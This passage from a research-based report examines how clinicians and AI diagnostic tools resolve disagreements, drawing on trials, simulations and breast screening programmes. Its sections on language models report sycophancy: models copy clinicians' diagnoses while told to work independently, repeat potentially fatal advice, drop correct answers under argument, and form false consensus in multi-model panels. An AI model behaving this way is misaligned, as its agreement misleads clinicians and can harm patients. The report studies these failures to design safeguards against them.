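When the AI was right, physicians were more accurate with the example X-rays than with the diagnosis alone, and when it was wrong, they were no less accurate. A good aid would produce this pattern, but the differences between displays were not statistically significant, and each physician saw only three X-rays with each display. The 70% that Solomon and colleagues describe as the method's overall accuracy covers only the X-rays that the AI got right. Across all the X-rays, accuracy was about 55% with examples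 and 52% with the diagnosis alone.

The lay people in Xu's study also saw similar images, which increased their agreement with both correct and wrong advice. Examples of only the AI's diagnosis may lead people to look for resemblances. A clinician who disagrees with the AI might learn more from examples of both diagnoses side by side, but neither study tried this.

Step-by-step reasoning is another kind of evidence a clinician can check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

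| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 right | Radiologists matched correct advice | Radiologists matched wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on list) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

(The last two columns cover correct diagnoses with correct explanations and wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations.)

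Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning helped radiologists find GPT-4's errors. But the two groups matched wrong advice equally often, and GPT-4 itself was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better after adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but there was no significant benefit in an analysis limited to cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong.

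When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through a faulty step-by-step explanation, radiologists still gave the same diagnosis 94% of the time. *AI Consilium* describes a similar result from Umerenkov and colleagues, in which model-written explanations increased physicians' agreement with diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors.

Radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses, matching most of GPT-4's wrong first choices. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages people from considering anything else. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases in each format.

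Even with explanations, physicians in a lung cancer study were poor at separating good advice from bad. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) asked 20 physicians to predict whether immunotherapy would control a patient's cancer, first alone and then with a model that showed how much each feature contributed to its prediction. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. The physicians adopted 74.5% of the model's correct suggestions, but lung cancer experts also adopted 72.2% of its wrong ones, and non-experts 63.6%. No group saw the model's advice without explanations, so the study cannot show whether explanations made physicians more or less likely to accept wrong advice.

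These results are consistent with *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026). They found that explanations can increase trust but may also lead clinicians to trust incorrect advice too much. They recommend that researchers aim for appropriate trust, meaning that clinicians rely on AI only when its advice deserves it.

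### Making clinicians think before they accept

Forced reflection, in which the software makes clinicians think before accepting advice, does not depend on the quality of an explanation. The clinician-first design is a simple version. In Xu's study, the share of physicians classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the AI's answer and written explanation first than among those who committed to a diagnosis first. Final accuracy was about the same with either order.

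A 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To Trust or to Think*, reported that forcing people to reflect can reduce overreliance. A warning may have a similar effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 study of non-experts doing a simulated medical task, found that a warning made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. But an intervention that makes clinicians suspicious of all advice would also reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance, so researchers have to measure both.

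Farahmandazad and Yoo (2026), in *From Confidence to Checking*, propose an experiment that would vary explanations and forced reflection when clinicians and AI disagree. They argue that clinicians first monitor their own judgment and then decide what to do about it, and that the two aids affect different stages of this response. If they are right, a hospital might need both aids.

### When a confidence score can settle a disagreement

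A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model reports 90% confidence for 100 patients, it is right for about 90 of them. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A model that is right for 80% of patients and reports 80% confidence for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its score cannot help a clinician decide which advice to accept.

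Suppose a model chooses between two possible answers for each of 200 patients. It reports 90% confidence for 100 of them and 70% for the other 100, and it is calibrated at both levels.

| Stated confidence | Model right | Clinician right | Disagreements | Model right in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| 70% | 70 of 100 | 74 of 100 | 40 | 18 (45%) |

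The score is accurate over all 200 patients but too high in the disagreements, because it also reflects the easier patients whom the clinician and the model both diagnose correctly. A clinician who trusts the 70% score will follow the model in those 40 disagreements and be wrong in 22 of them. Following the model in every disagreement gives 160 correct diagnoses, compared with 164 if the clinician follows it only when its score is 90%.

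A confidence score helps to settle disagreements only if it is calibrated on cases where the model and the clinician disagree. A hospital could calculate how often the model was right in those cases at each confidence level, separately for trainees and specialists, and display that figure. To do this, the hospital would need records of clinicians' initial judgments, a reference standard, and enough disagreements at each level.

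How the software displays the score matters too, as the effect of the 60% red flag on the veterinary radiologists showed.

A clinician's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right once the advice has influenced it. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners' correct diagnoses fell by 24 points after wrong AI output, while their confidence rose by 5.7 points. If a hospital wants to weigh the clinician's confidence against the model's, it should record the clinician's confidence before showing the advice.

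### Uses of explanations beyond accuracy

Explanations can be useful even if they do not improve the average decision. They sometimes contain a clue that could reveal an error, such as the missing muscle test in the Lahore case. Developers can also study explanations of many wrong answers when no patient is waiting. They might discover that a skin cancer model responds to the pen marks doctors draw around suspicious moles, and then retrain it.

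Clinicians also have to justify decisions to patients. A patient who agrees to surgery because a model changed the doctor's mind will probably want a better reason than a percentage. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* notes that European transparency standards require explainability, and that physicians and patients ask for it. But Spitzer and colleagues caution that a language model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A dermatologist can still check the mole for the features the explanation mentions and point out to the patient any that are there, such as an irregular border.

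## Discussing a disagreement with a language model

Clinicians can discuss a disagreement with a language model, whereas they can only accept or ignore a heat map. They can ask why the model ruled out a disease, point to a test result it overlooked or argue for another diagnosis. The discussion may expose a mistake by the clinician or the model. But it also gives the model the clinician's opinion, and the model may then change its answer because the clinician made a good point or only because the clinician disagreed.

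Clinicians seldom argue with a language model on their own initiative. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases. Most used the model to look things up or to confirm what they already thought. They scanned long answers, picked out one reassuring detail and moved on. They engaged more deeply when the task had more structure, such as when the model played a specialist who needed a formal clinical note.

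### A structured conversation

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built such a structure by giving GPT-4 a long set of instructions, without retraining it. The conversation has five steps:

1. The clinician and the model each assess the case.
2. The model puts both sets of diagnoses in one table and marks whether the clinician, the model or both proposed each one.
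3. The model critiques every diagnosis, with the evidence for and against it.
4. The clinician can question the model or argue with it.
5. The clinician submits a final answer.

For the Lahore patient with drooping eyelids, the table might look like this.

| Diagnosis | Proposed by | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myasthenia gravis | Clinician | Antibodies in the blood, weakness that grows through the day | None in the file |
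| ALS | Model | An electrical muscle test | The file contains no such test |

A table makes the two diagnoses easier to compare than separate paragraphs do, and it makes the missing test stand out. But the model writes the table, so the table can contain the model's mistakes. During the trial, the model wrongly classified a patient's temperature of 99.6°F as a fever, which starts at 100.4°F. When the physician pointed this out, the model immediately agreed. It was right to agree, but a model that always agrees would also have agreed with a physician who was wrong.

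### What the trial found

The participants were 70 US physicians, 39 residents and 31 attendings. The six written cases, one-hour limit and scoring were the same as in Goh's trial, so a score is again a percentage of rubric points. The 27 physicians in the model-first group saw the model's assessment before giving their own. The 43 in the model-second group answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat and kept or revised those answers.

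| | Average score | Gain over usual resources (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 75% | |
| Model second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Model first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| Model alone | 87% | |

Everett and colleagues report the model's own score as 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract. The table uses 87%, which appears to be an average like the other figures. The 90% is probably the median of 89.5%, rounded up. With either figure, the physicians did not beat the model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed many such studies in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and also found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they call the evidence highly uncertain.

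The trial had no separate group of physicians who worked without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of the model-second group, so the rise to 82% shows how much the same physicians improved after a second look at each case. Some of them might have improved without a model. They also knew that AI advice was coming and may have put less effort into their first answers, although 75% is close to the score of the unaided physicians in Goh's trial. The comparison between 75% and 85% is stronger in one respect, because it is between two randomly assigned groups and a second look cannot explain the difference.

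Everett and colleagues had each physician's answers from before and after seeing the model's advice, so they could measure how individual answers changed, which Goh's trial could not. They gave a separate score to the final diagnosis and proposed next steps, the parts of an answer that a physician would act on. After the physicians saw the advice, this score rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four. A one-point fall could mean a switch from the best diagnosis to a vaguer one or merely a less useful next test, which would have very different consequences for a patient.

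It's hard to say which step of the conversation produced the gains. The comparison table was optional in the model-first group, and in the model-second group the model failed to produce it in 10% of cases. A third of the physicians in the model-second group pasted in their answers and discussed nothing further with the model, yet all of them changed something. Everett and colleagues credit the design as a whole, because the model alone scored about as well as in Goh's trial but the physicians using it did better than Goh's. But these physicians also watched a live demonstration, and only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% of Goh's participants.

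The written cases contained the history, examination and test results that a physician would normally have to collect. The physicians therefore could not order another test to settle a disagreement, which is what the surveyed cardiologists said they would do. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

The model-first group scored 3 points higher overall, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group led by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). Physicians may have taken more of the advice when it came first, as the veterinary radiologists did. But the advice also differed between the groups, because in the other group the model had already read the physician's answers.

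### How the clinician's opinion gets into the model's answer

The model had instructions to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed that it did not seem to do so, and Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 sessions on two of the cases. When the model had received the physician's answers first, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had received only the case, one of its 29 lists (3%) included all three diagnoses of a physician who had worked on the same case. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

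The model anchors on the physician's diagnoses because it generates its answer from all the text in the conversation. Instructing it to disregard the diagnoses does not remove them from that text.

Training probably makes the problem worse. Developers adjust language models using people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate answers higher if the answers agree with them. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. Clinicians can notice explicit agreement, such as "you're right", but copied diagnoses are harder to spot because they appear under the heading of the model's own analysis.

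Even occasional copying can greatly reduce how much the model helps the clinician. Consider again a clinician who is right 75% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors and two possible answers. Suppose the model copies the clinician's answer for half of the patients and works independently on the rest.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Independent model | Model that copies half the time |
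|---|---|---|
| Model and clinician agree | 700 | 850 |
| Clinician right when they agree | 96% | 84% |
| Clinician's errors that the model contradicts | 225 of 250 | about 113 of 250 |

The copying model contradicts only half as many of the clinician's mistakes. When it agrees with the clinician, their answer is wrong one time in six instead of one in 28, so its agreement should be much less reassuring. The clinician would not be able to tell from the screen which kind of model they were using.

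### Sharing a good list and sharing a bad one

A sample of 58 sessions is small, and the researchers looked for anchoring because they already suspected it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) followed up with a much larger set of simulations in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. When they gave GPT-4o the first answers of physicians from the trial, the share of its lists containing at least three of the physician's diagnoses rose from 8% to 79%.

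Their main experiment used 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight models, some with several settings for how much reasoning the model does before answering, which made 21 versions in all. Each version worked on every case 20 times in each of three conditions:

- with the case alone;
- with the case and an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, which included the correct diagnosis;
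- with the case and a misleading list, from which the researchers had removed the correct diagnosis and in which they had replaced the next steps with poor ones.

In the last two conditions, the instructions again told the model to do its own analysis.

With the expert's list, the models named the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 versions improved. A model could achieve this by copying from the list, which included the correct diagnosis. With the misleading list, the models named the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, Meta's Llama 3.3 lost 17.2 and GPT-5 without reasoning lost 10.4. At its higher reasoning settings, GPT-5 lost only 1.7 to 4.4 points, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

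Sharing led to an average loss of 5 points in cases where the clinician had missed the right diagnosis and a gain of 20 where the clinician had already thought of it. The loss is more serious than its size suggests, because a second opinion is most useful when the clinician has missed the diagnosis. Such cases are common enough to matter. In Everett's trial, 25 of the physicians' 92 first answers lacked both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it.

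This distinction also explains an apparently contrary result. In 2025, Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that physicians' input improved the diagnoses of language models. They tested five models on 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. When the models received the combined diagnosis lists of several resident physicians, they more often included the correct diagnosis and more often ranked it first. A single physician's list sometimes improved a model's diagnoses and sometimes made them worse.

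A combined list is more likely to contain the right diagnosis than one person's list, so a model that borrows from a clinician's list will usually do better. Given the average effects that Lopez and colleagues measured, a clinician's input would improve a model's list overall if the clinician's own list contained the right diagnosis in more than about 21% of cases, which is probably true of most clinicians. The two studies are therefore compatible, because clinicians' input can make a model's answers more accurate while making the model less useful for catching clinicians' mistakes.

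Models copied dangerous advice too. Clinicians rated the misleading next steps by the harm they could cause, from mild harm to death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues then kept only the steps that a model had proposed in more than half of its runs. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that were repeated from 32% to 5% and kept 73% of the helpful steps from the expert's list. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% but was still 30%.

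A simpler remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. In tests on three models, adding that the clinician lacked confidence in their reasoning recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading lists, and the models still benefited from good lists. Clinicians who are wrong but feel certain would need this sentence most, so the software would have to add it every time. However, no wording reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the potentially fatal steps.

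### Whether a model gives way in an argument

Lopez and colleagues next tested how models respond when a clinician openly argues with them. They took runs in which the model's list contained the correct diagnosis and asked the model to choose one final answer. A simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible but wrong one if it had chosen correctly. An ideal model would switch every time its first choice was wrong and would otherwise keep its answer.

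The last column of the table applies each model's results to the earlier example, in which a clinician and a model disagree about 300 of 1,000 patients. The model is initially right about 225 of those 300, and the clinician argues with it every time.

| Model | Wrong model accepted the correct diagnosis | Correct model accepted a wrong diagnosis | Model right after the argument, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
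| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 99.6% | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 82 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 127 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 187 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 219 |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 231 |

If the model never changed its answer, it would be right about 225 patients. Arguing with most of these models would therefore make their answers less accurate. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 mostly repeated the clinician's opinion. After 300 arguments, GPT-5 with more reasoning would be right about only six more patients than if it had never changed its answer.

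The discrimination measure used earlier for clinicians also applies to models, with the clinician's argument treated as the advice. GPT-5 had a $d'$ of about 1.2 without reasoning and about 0.9 with more reasoning, so by this measure reasoning did not make it better at telling good arguments from bad. Reasoning did change its response bias, from leaning towards accepting arguments to leaning strongly towards rejecting them. The comparison is rough because each version got different cases wrong and so faced arguments about different patients.

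How much a clinician can learn from a model switching to their answer depends on the model. Before the argument, the clinician in the example has a 25% chance of being right in a disagreement. If GPT-4o then switches to the clinician's answer, the chance rises only to 26%, because GPT-4o does this for nearly everyone. If GPT-5 with more reasoning switches, the chance rises to about 59%. A clinician who does not know how readily a model switches could feel equally vindicated in both cases.

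Weak arguments persuaded models less often than strong ones in 20 of the 21 versions, but GPT-4o still abandoned a correct diagnosis 89% of the time for one that the patient's data contradicted. The effect of giving reasons differed between models. GPT-5 without reasoning dropped a correct answer in 46% of cases when the clinician gave reasons and in 17% when the clinician just asserted the wrong diagnosis. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43% of cases with reasons and 74% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as expert authority, though they could not test this.

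The arguments in these simulations were short and polished, unlike much of what a busy clinician would type. Some models' training data may have included the published cases, which could have made those models less likely to abandon correct answers. The difference between GPT-5 with and without reasoning shows how much a single setting can affect the results. The results apply only to the versions tested, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on the version it uses.

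### When several models agree

If one model is easily swayed, a hospital might try asking several. Some developers build systems in which multiple copies of a language model take on roles such as cardiologist or radiologist, discuss a case and produce a joint answer. Unanimous agreement is stronger evidence when the judgments are independent. If five judges choose independently between two answers and each is right 80% of the time, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of their unanimous answers will be wrong. If four of them repeat the first, 20% of their unanimous answers will be wrong.

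In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), Zhu, Gu and colleagues examined how panels of language models reach agreement. They used another language model to check the discussions in 14,400 runs, which covered six kinds of panel and six sets of medical questions.

| Problem | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Members repeated their first views instead of rechecking the evidence | 98.4% |
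| The final answer gave undue weight to a member's role | 28.8% |
| A member stated something the text or image did not support | 16.6% |
| The final answer ignored contradictions between members' reasons | 5.5% |
| A wrong majority overrode a correct minority | 5.1% |

A discussion counted toward the 98.4% if it contained even one repetition, and a panel member with a sound view has reason to repeat it, so the figure is less worrying than it looks. The checking model was also stricter than the medical experts who reviewed a sample of its work, so some of the other figures may be too high.

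The smaller figures are more troubling because they show how an error can become a consensus. In one case, a panel member chose the right answer but mistook a label on a tissue specimen for a surgical clamp, and later discussion built on the mistake. Members can also agree on an answer for reasons that cannot all be true, and a clinician who reads only the joint answer won't see the contradiction. Discussion did not reliably improve accuracy either, and many panels scored lower than a single model where that model was already strong.

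The same risk exists in Everett's comparison table, which can mark a diagnosis as proposed by "both". If the model read the clinician's list first, it may only have repeated the clinician's idea, but the clinician will naturally take the label as confirmation.

### Recording the model's answer first

A hospital can avoid much of this by recording the model's answer before the model sees the clinician's. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that give way easily. Software can save the model's answer and hide it, so the clinician does not have to see it before giving their own.

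Neither order in Everett's trial kept both opinions independent. In the model-first group, the physicians had seen the model's answer before giving theirs, and in the model-second group the model had the physicians' answers. A procedure that protects both would work as follows:

1. The software sends the model the patient's information, without the clinician's diagnosis, and saves the reply.
2. The clinician records an initial judgment without seeing that reply.
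3. The software shows both answers and builds the comparison table from the saved versions.
4. The clinician and the model discuss the case, and the software saves any new answer from the model separately.

The second answer may well be better, as Lam's results suggest, particularly if the clinician has given the model information missing from the record. The clinician can compare the two answers to see what changed and ask which new fact justifies the change. If there is none, the model probably changed its answer only because the clinician disagreed.

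Neither Everett's trial nor the simulations tested this full procedure, and the first step is harder in a hospital than in a study. Lopez and colleagues removed all clinical reasoning from their published cases before giving them to the models, but a real record is full of it. An emergency physician may write "likely pneumonia" in the first note, and the tests that follow will reflect that suspicion. The software could leave out sections that state a diagnosis, but the record would still include the chest X-ray ordered because of that suspicion and still lack any scan that nobody thought to request.

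## Bringing in a second clinician to settle the disagreement

Once a hospital has recorded the clinician's answer and the AI model's, it can refer the case to another clinician or a panel instead of letting the contradicted clinician choose between them. This is called arbitration. Breast screening programs already use it when two radiologists disagree about a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so most of the practical evidence comes from those programs.

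### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues compare AI as advisor with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A clinician and the model judge the case without seeing each other's answer.
2. If they agree, that answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second clinician judges the case and settles it.

When a question has two possible answers, bringing in a second clinician amounts to a majority vote among the first clinician, the AI model and the second clinician, who votes only if the first two disagree. The second clinician has to be good at diagnosing the patient but, unlike a clinician who receives advice, doesn't have to be good at judging advice.

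If both clinicians have accuracy $p_H$, the model has accuracy $p_{AI}$ and all three make independent errors, the team's accuracy is

$$p_H\,p_{AI} \;+\; p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H \;+\; (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

The first term covers cases where the first clinician and the model are both right. The second covers cases where only the first clinician is right and the tie-breaker sides with them. The third covers cases where only the model is right and the tie-breaker sides with it.

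The clinician in the earlier example is right 75% of the time and the model 90%. Out of 1,000 patients, they agree on 700 and are correct on 675 of those. The other 300 go to the tie-breaker, who gets 225 right. The team is therefore right on 900 patients, or 90%, compared with 81% when the same clinician received the model's advice and decided alone.

That is still no better than the model alone. To beat the model, the tie-breaker has to be right more often than the model is when it and the first clinician disagree, which in this example means more than 75% of the time. The next table shows how much accuracy depends on who breaks the tie, with the same first clinician and model and assuming independent errors.

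| Who breaks the tie | Right in disagreements | Team accuracy | Extra judgments per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker colleague | 60% | 85.5% | 300 |
| A colleague as good as the first clinician | 75% | 90% | 300 |
| The majority of three such colleagues | 84% | 93% | 900 |
| A specialist | 90% | 94.5% | 300 |

Consulting one specialist improves accuracy more than consulting three ordinary colleagues, and it requires a third as many judgments. But even a tie-breaker who was always right could not help the 25 patients for whom the first clinician and the model agree on the wrong answer, because nobody refers those cases.

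### A comparison built from old judgments

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI as advisor using the ten datasets described earlier. For each case, they took every possible pair of judgments from people who had worked without AI and calculated what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than AI as advisor in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The tree needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

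The tree also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons where the AI gave people explanations. It did worse in three, all on the fake hotel reviews, where people judging alone were barely more accurate than chance and so made poor tie-breakers.

The gain comes from disagreements in which the model was right. As noted earlier, people judging without advice were right in 71% of these, compared with 34% for people who received the model's advice. When the model was wrong, people without advice were right in 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for those with advice. Per 100 cases, the model was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in about 13. Tie-breakers would therefore have settled about 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, compared with about 18 for people with advice.

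Always following the model would also have settled 21 correctly. On these figures, the second person made up for the first person's reluctance to take advice but added little to the model's accuracy, partly because people and models tended to get the same cases wrong.

Stronger tie-breakers made the tree more accurate. When the first person came from the weakest third of participants, a tie-breaker from the strongest third made the tree 17 points more accurate than AI advice. When the first person was also from the strongest third, the gain was 5.6 points. With a tie-breaker from the weakest third, the tree did slightly worse than AI advice. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior doctors for tie-breaking, since they would then see only the contested cases.

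These results did not come from clinics using the tree. The people whose answers broke the ties did not know that anyone had disagreed, and they never saw the AI's answer. In a hospital, a tie-breaker would know that the case was contested and might look harder or side with a colleague they trust. The first clinician might also take less care, knowing that someone else will step in. The tree works best for yes-or-no questions. For the emergency patient with lupus, a second physician could have named a third disease, leaving three opinions and no majority.

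### Double reading and arbitration

Breast screening programs decide whether to recall each woman, meaning invite her back for more tests. Many countries have two people read each mammogram. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian study, supports this practice. It found that for 23% of the cancers found at screening, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer. A program that recalled women only when both readers agreed would have missed those cancers.

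Programs differ in how they settle disagreements between readers. In Germany, if either radiologist finds a mammogram suspicious, both meet with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. In the UK, some centers arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, and others arbitrate every proposed recall. The two readings are not always independent. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and in four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

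Researchers have added AI to this process in several ways, which give it very different roles in a disagreement.

ScreenTrustCAD came closest to the confirmation tree. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms. The radiologists did not see the AI's result while reading, and cases flagged by any of the three went to a consensus discussion. This let the researchers compare different combinations of readers on the same women. According to the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, a ratio of 1.04 (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09), so replacing one radiologist with the AI did not reduce the number of cancers found.

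MASAI, a randomized trial of almost 106,000 Swedish women, used AI mainly to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, with two assigned to higher-risk images. The radiologists could also use the AI's findings. The AI therefore had no separate vote, and the trial is better evidence about AI-supported screening as a whole than about how to settle a disagreement.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, which labeled the least suspicious mammograms as normal in the worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it gave no sign until the radiologist had entered a normal reading. It then showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted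 the radiologist to reconsider. This is the silent design described earlier, with the consensus conference as an extra check on any reading the radiologist changed.

**The NHS arbitration study** (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*) tested Google's AI as the second reader on old mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centers. It compared a procedure that used the two original readers' decisions with one that replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Pairs of NHS readers then arbitrated the cases from both procedures under each center's usual rules. Their decisions had no effect on the women's care.

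In a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) kept both radiologists and added an AI. They sent every mammogram with the AI's highest risk score to the consensus conference, even if both radiologists had called it normal.

### Cancers found, recalls and workload

| | Cancers found at screening, with AI and without | Women recalled, with AI and without | Human workload with AI |
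|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD (one radiologist plus AI) | 261 and 250 | 4% fewer with AI | One radiologist's reading instead of two |
| MASAI | 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 | 2.2% and 2.0% (interim result) | 44% fewer readings |
| PRAIM | 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000 | 3.7% and 3.8% | No direct comparison |
| NHS study (Warren and colleagues) | 7.8 and 7.6 per 1,000 | 3.9% and 4.2% | 50% fewer readings, 53% more arbitrations |
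| Third reader (Lehnen and colleagues) | 7.5 and 6.8 per 1,000 | 5.5% and 4.5% | Same readings, 61% more conference cases |

The rows don't show which design is best, because the countries, AI products and thresholds all differ. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled ScreenTrustCAD and MASAI with a Korean study but advised readers not to use the pooled result, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

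Some tumors found at screening grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. The number of interval cancers, which come to light after a clear mammogram and before the next one, is therefore a better measure of benefit than the number of cancers found at screening. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that in MASAI there were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 screened without it (1.76 per 1,000). HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the ratio of the two rates as 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

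The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure, which matters because it saved radiologists time. It did not show that interval cancers became rarer. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the two years after screening. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some may never have caused harm. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* adds that the trial used one AI system and one type of machine, and that most of the radiologists were experienced.

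The PRAIM figures need more care because the study did not assign women to the two groups at random. Some radiologists preferred the AI software for mammograms it had labeled normal and switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, and the gain in detection remained when they changed the method. More than half of the gain (0.6 of 1.0 per 1,000) was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

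The savings also depend on how long arbitration takes. Warren and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader would cut total reading time by 40%, assuming one arbitration takes five times as long as one reading. At the center that arbitrated only disagreements, the share of women who needed arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. If a center is short of senior readers, AI could move the bottleneck to them.

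A poorly chosen threshold can send many more cases to arbitration. Kelly and colleagues ran the same Google AI silently at two London services. It flagged 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. They had set the threshold using mammograms from about 2016, and the equipment and the readers' habits had since changed. After the threshold was reset, the AI flagged 6.7% and 10%. If the AI had been a live second reader, most of those extra flags would have gone to arbitration.

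### What happened to the cancers that arbitrators dismissed

In Kelly's simulation, which had no human arbitrators, replacing the second reader with AI raised cancer detection by about 18%. When Warren and colleagues added human arbitrators, detection was almost the same with AI as without it.

Their study followed the women for 39 months, so it shows what happened to those whom the AI flagged but the pairs of arbitrators dismissed. Of these women, 93 turned out to have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of the cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and the next screening round three years later found 52.

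The arbitrators also prevented many false alarms by overruling 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 wrong flags (73.8%). About one in 26 of the 2,400 AI flags they dismissed concerned a woman with cancer, compared with one in five of the women they recalled in the AI procedure. Recalling every woman whose flag they dismissed would have more than doubled recalls, from about 1,780 to almost 4,200.

Recalling all 93 women would not necessarily have found every cancer, either. Experts had marked the location of the tumor for 84 of them. The AI marked only the cancer in 24 of these cases, and marked it along with other areas in 20. In four cases, it found one of several tumors. In the remaining 36, it marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to see nothing there. Three-quarters of the 93 women had mammograms from an earlier round, which the AI did not analyze. The arbitrators may have compared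 the old and new mammograms, seen no change and felt reassured.

Warren and colleagues also had pairs arbitrate between human readers, which allows a rough comparison. The published percentages imply that the two original readers together flagged 51 of the interval and next-round cancers, and that arbitrators kept 21 (41%). When the AI took the second reader's place, the first reader and the AI flagged 124, and arbitrators kept 31 (25%). The arbitrators may have trusted the AI less than they would a colleague, but the AI's additional cancers may also have been harder to see, and many of its marks were in the wrong place.

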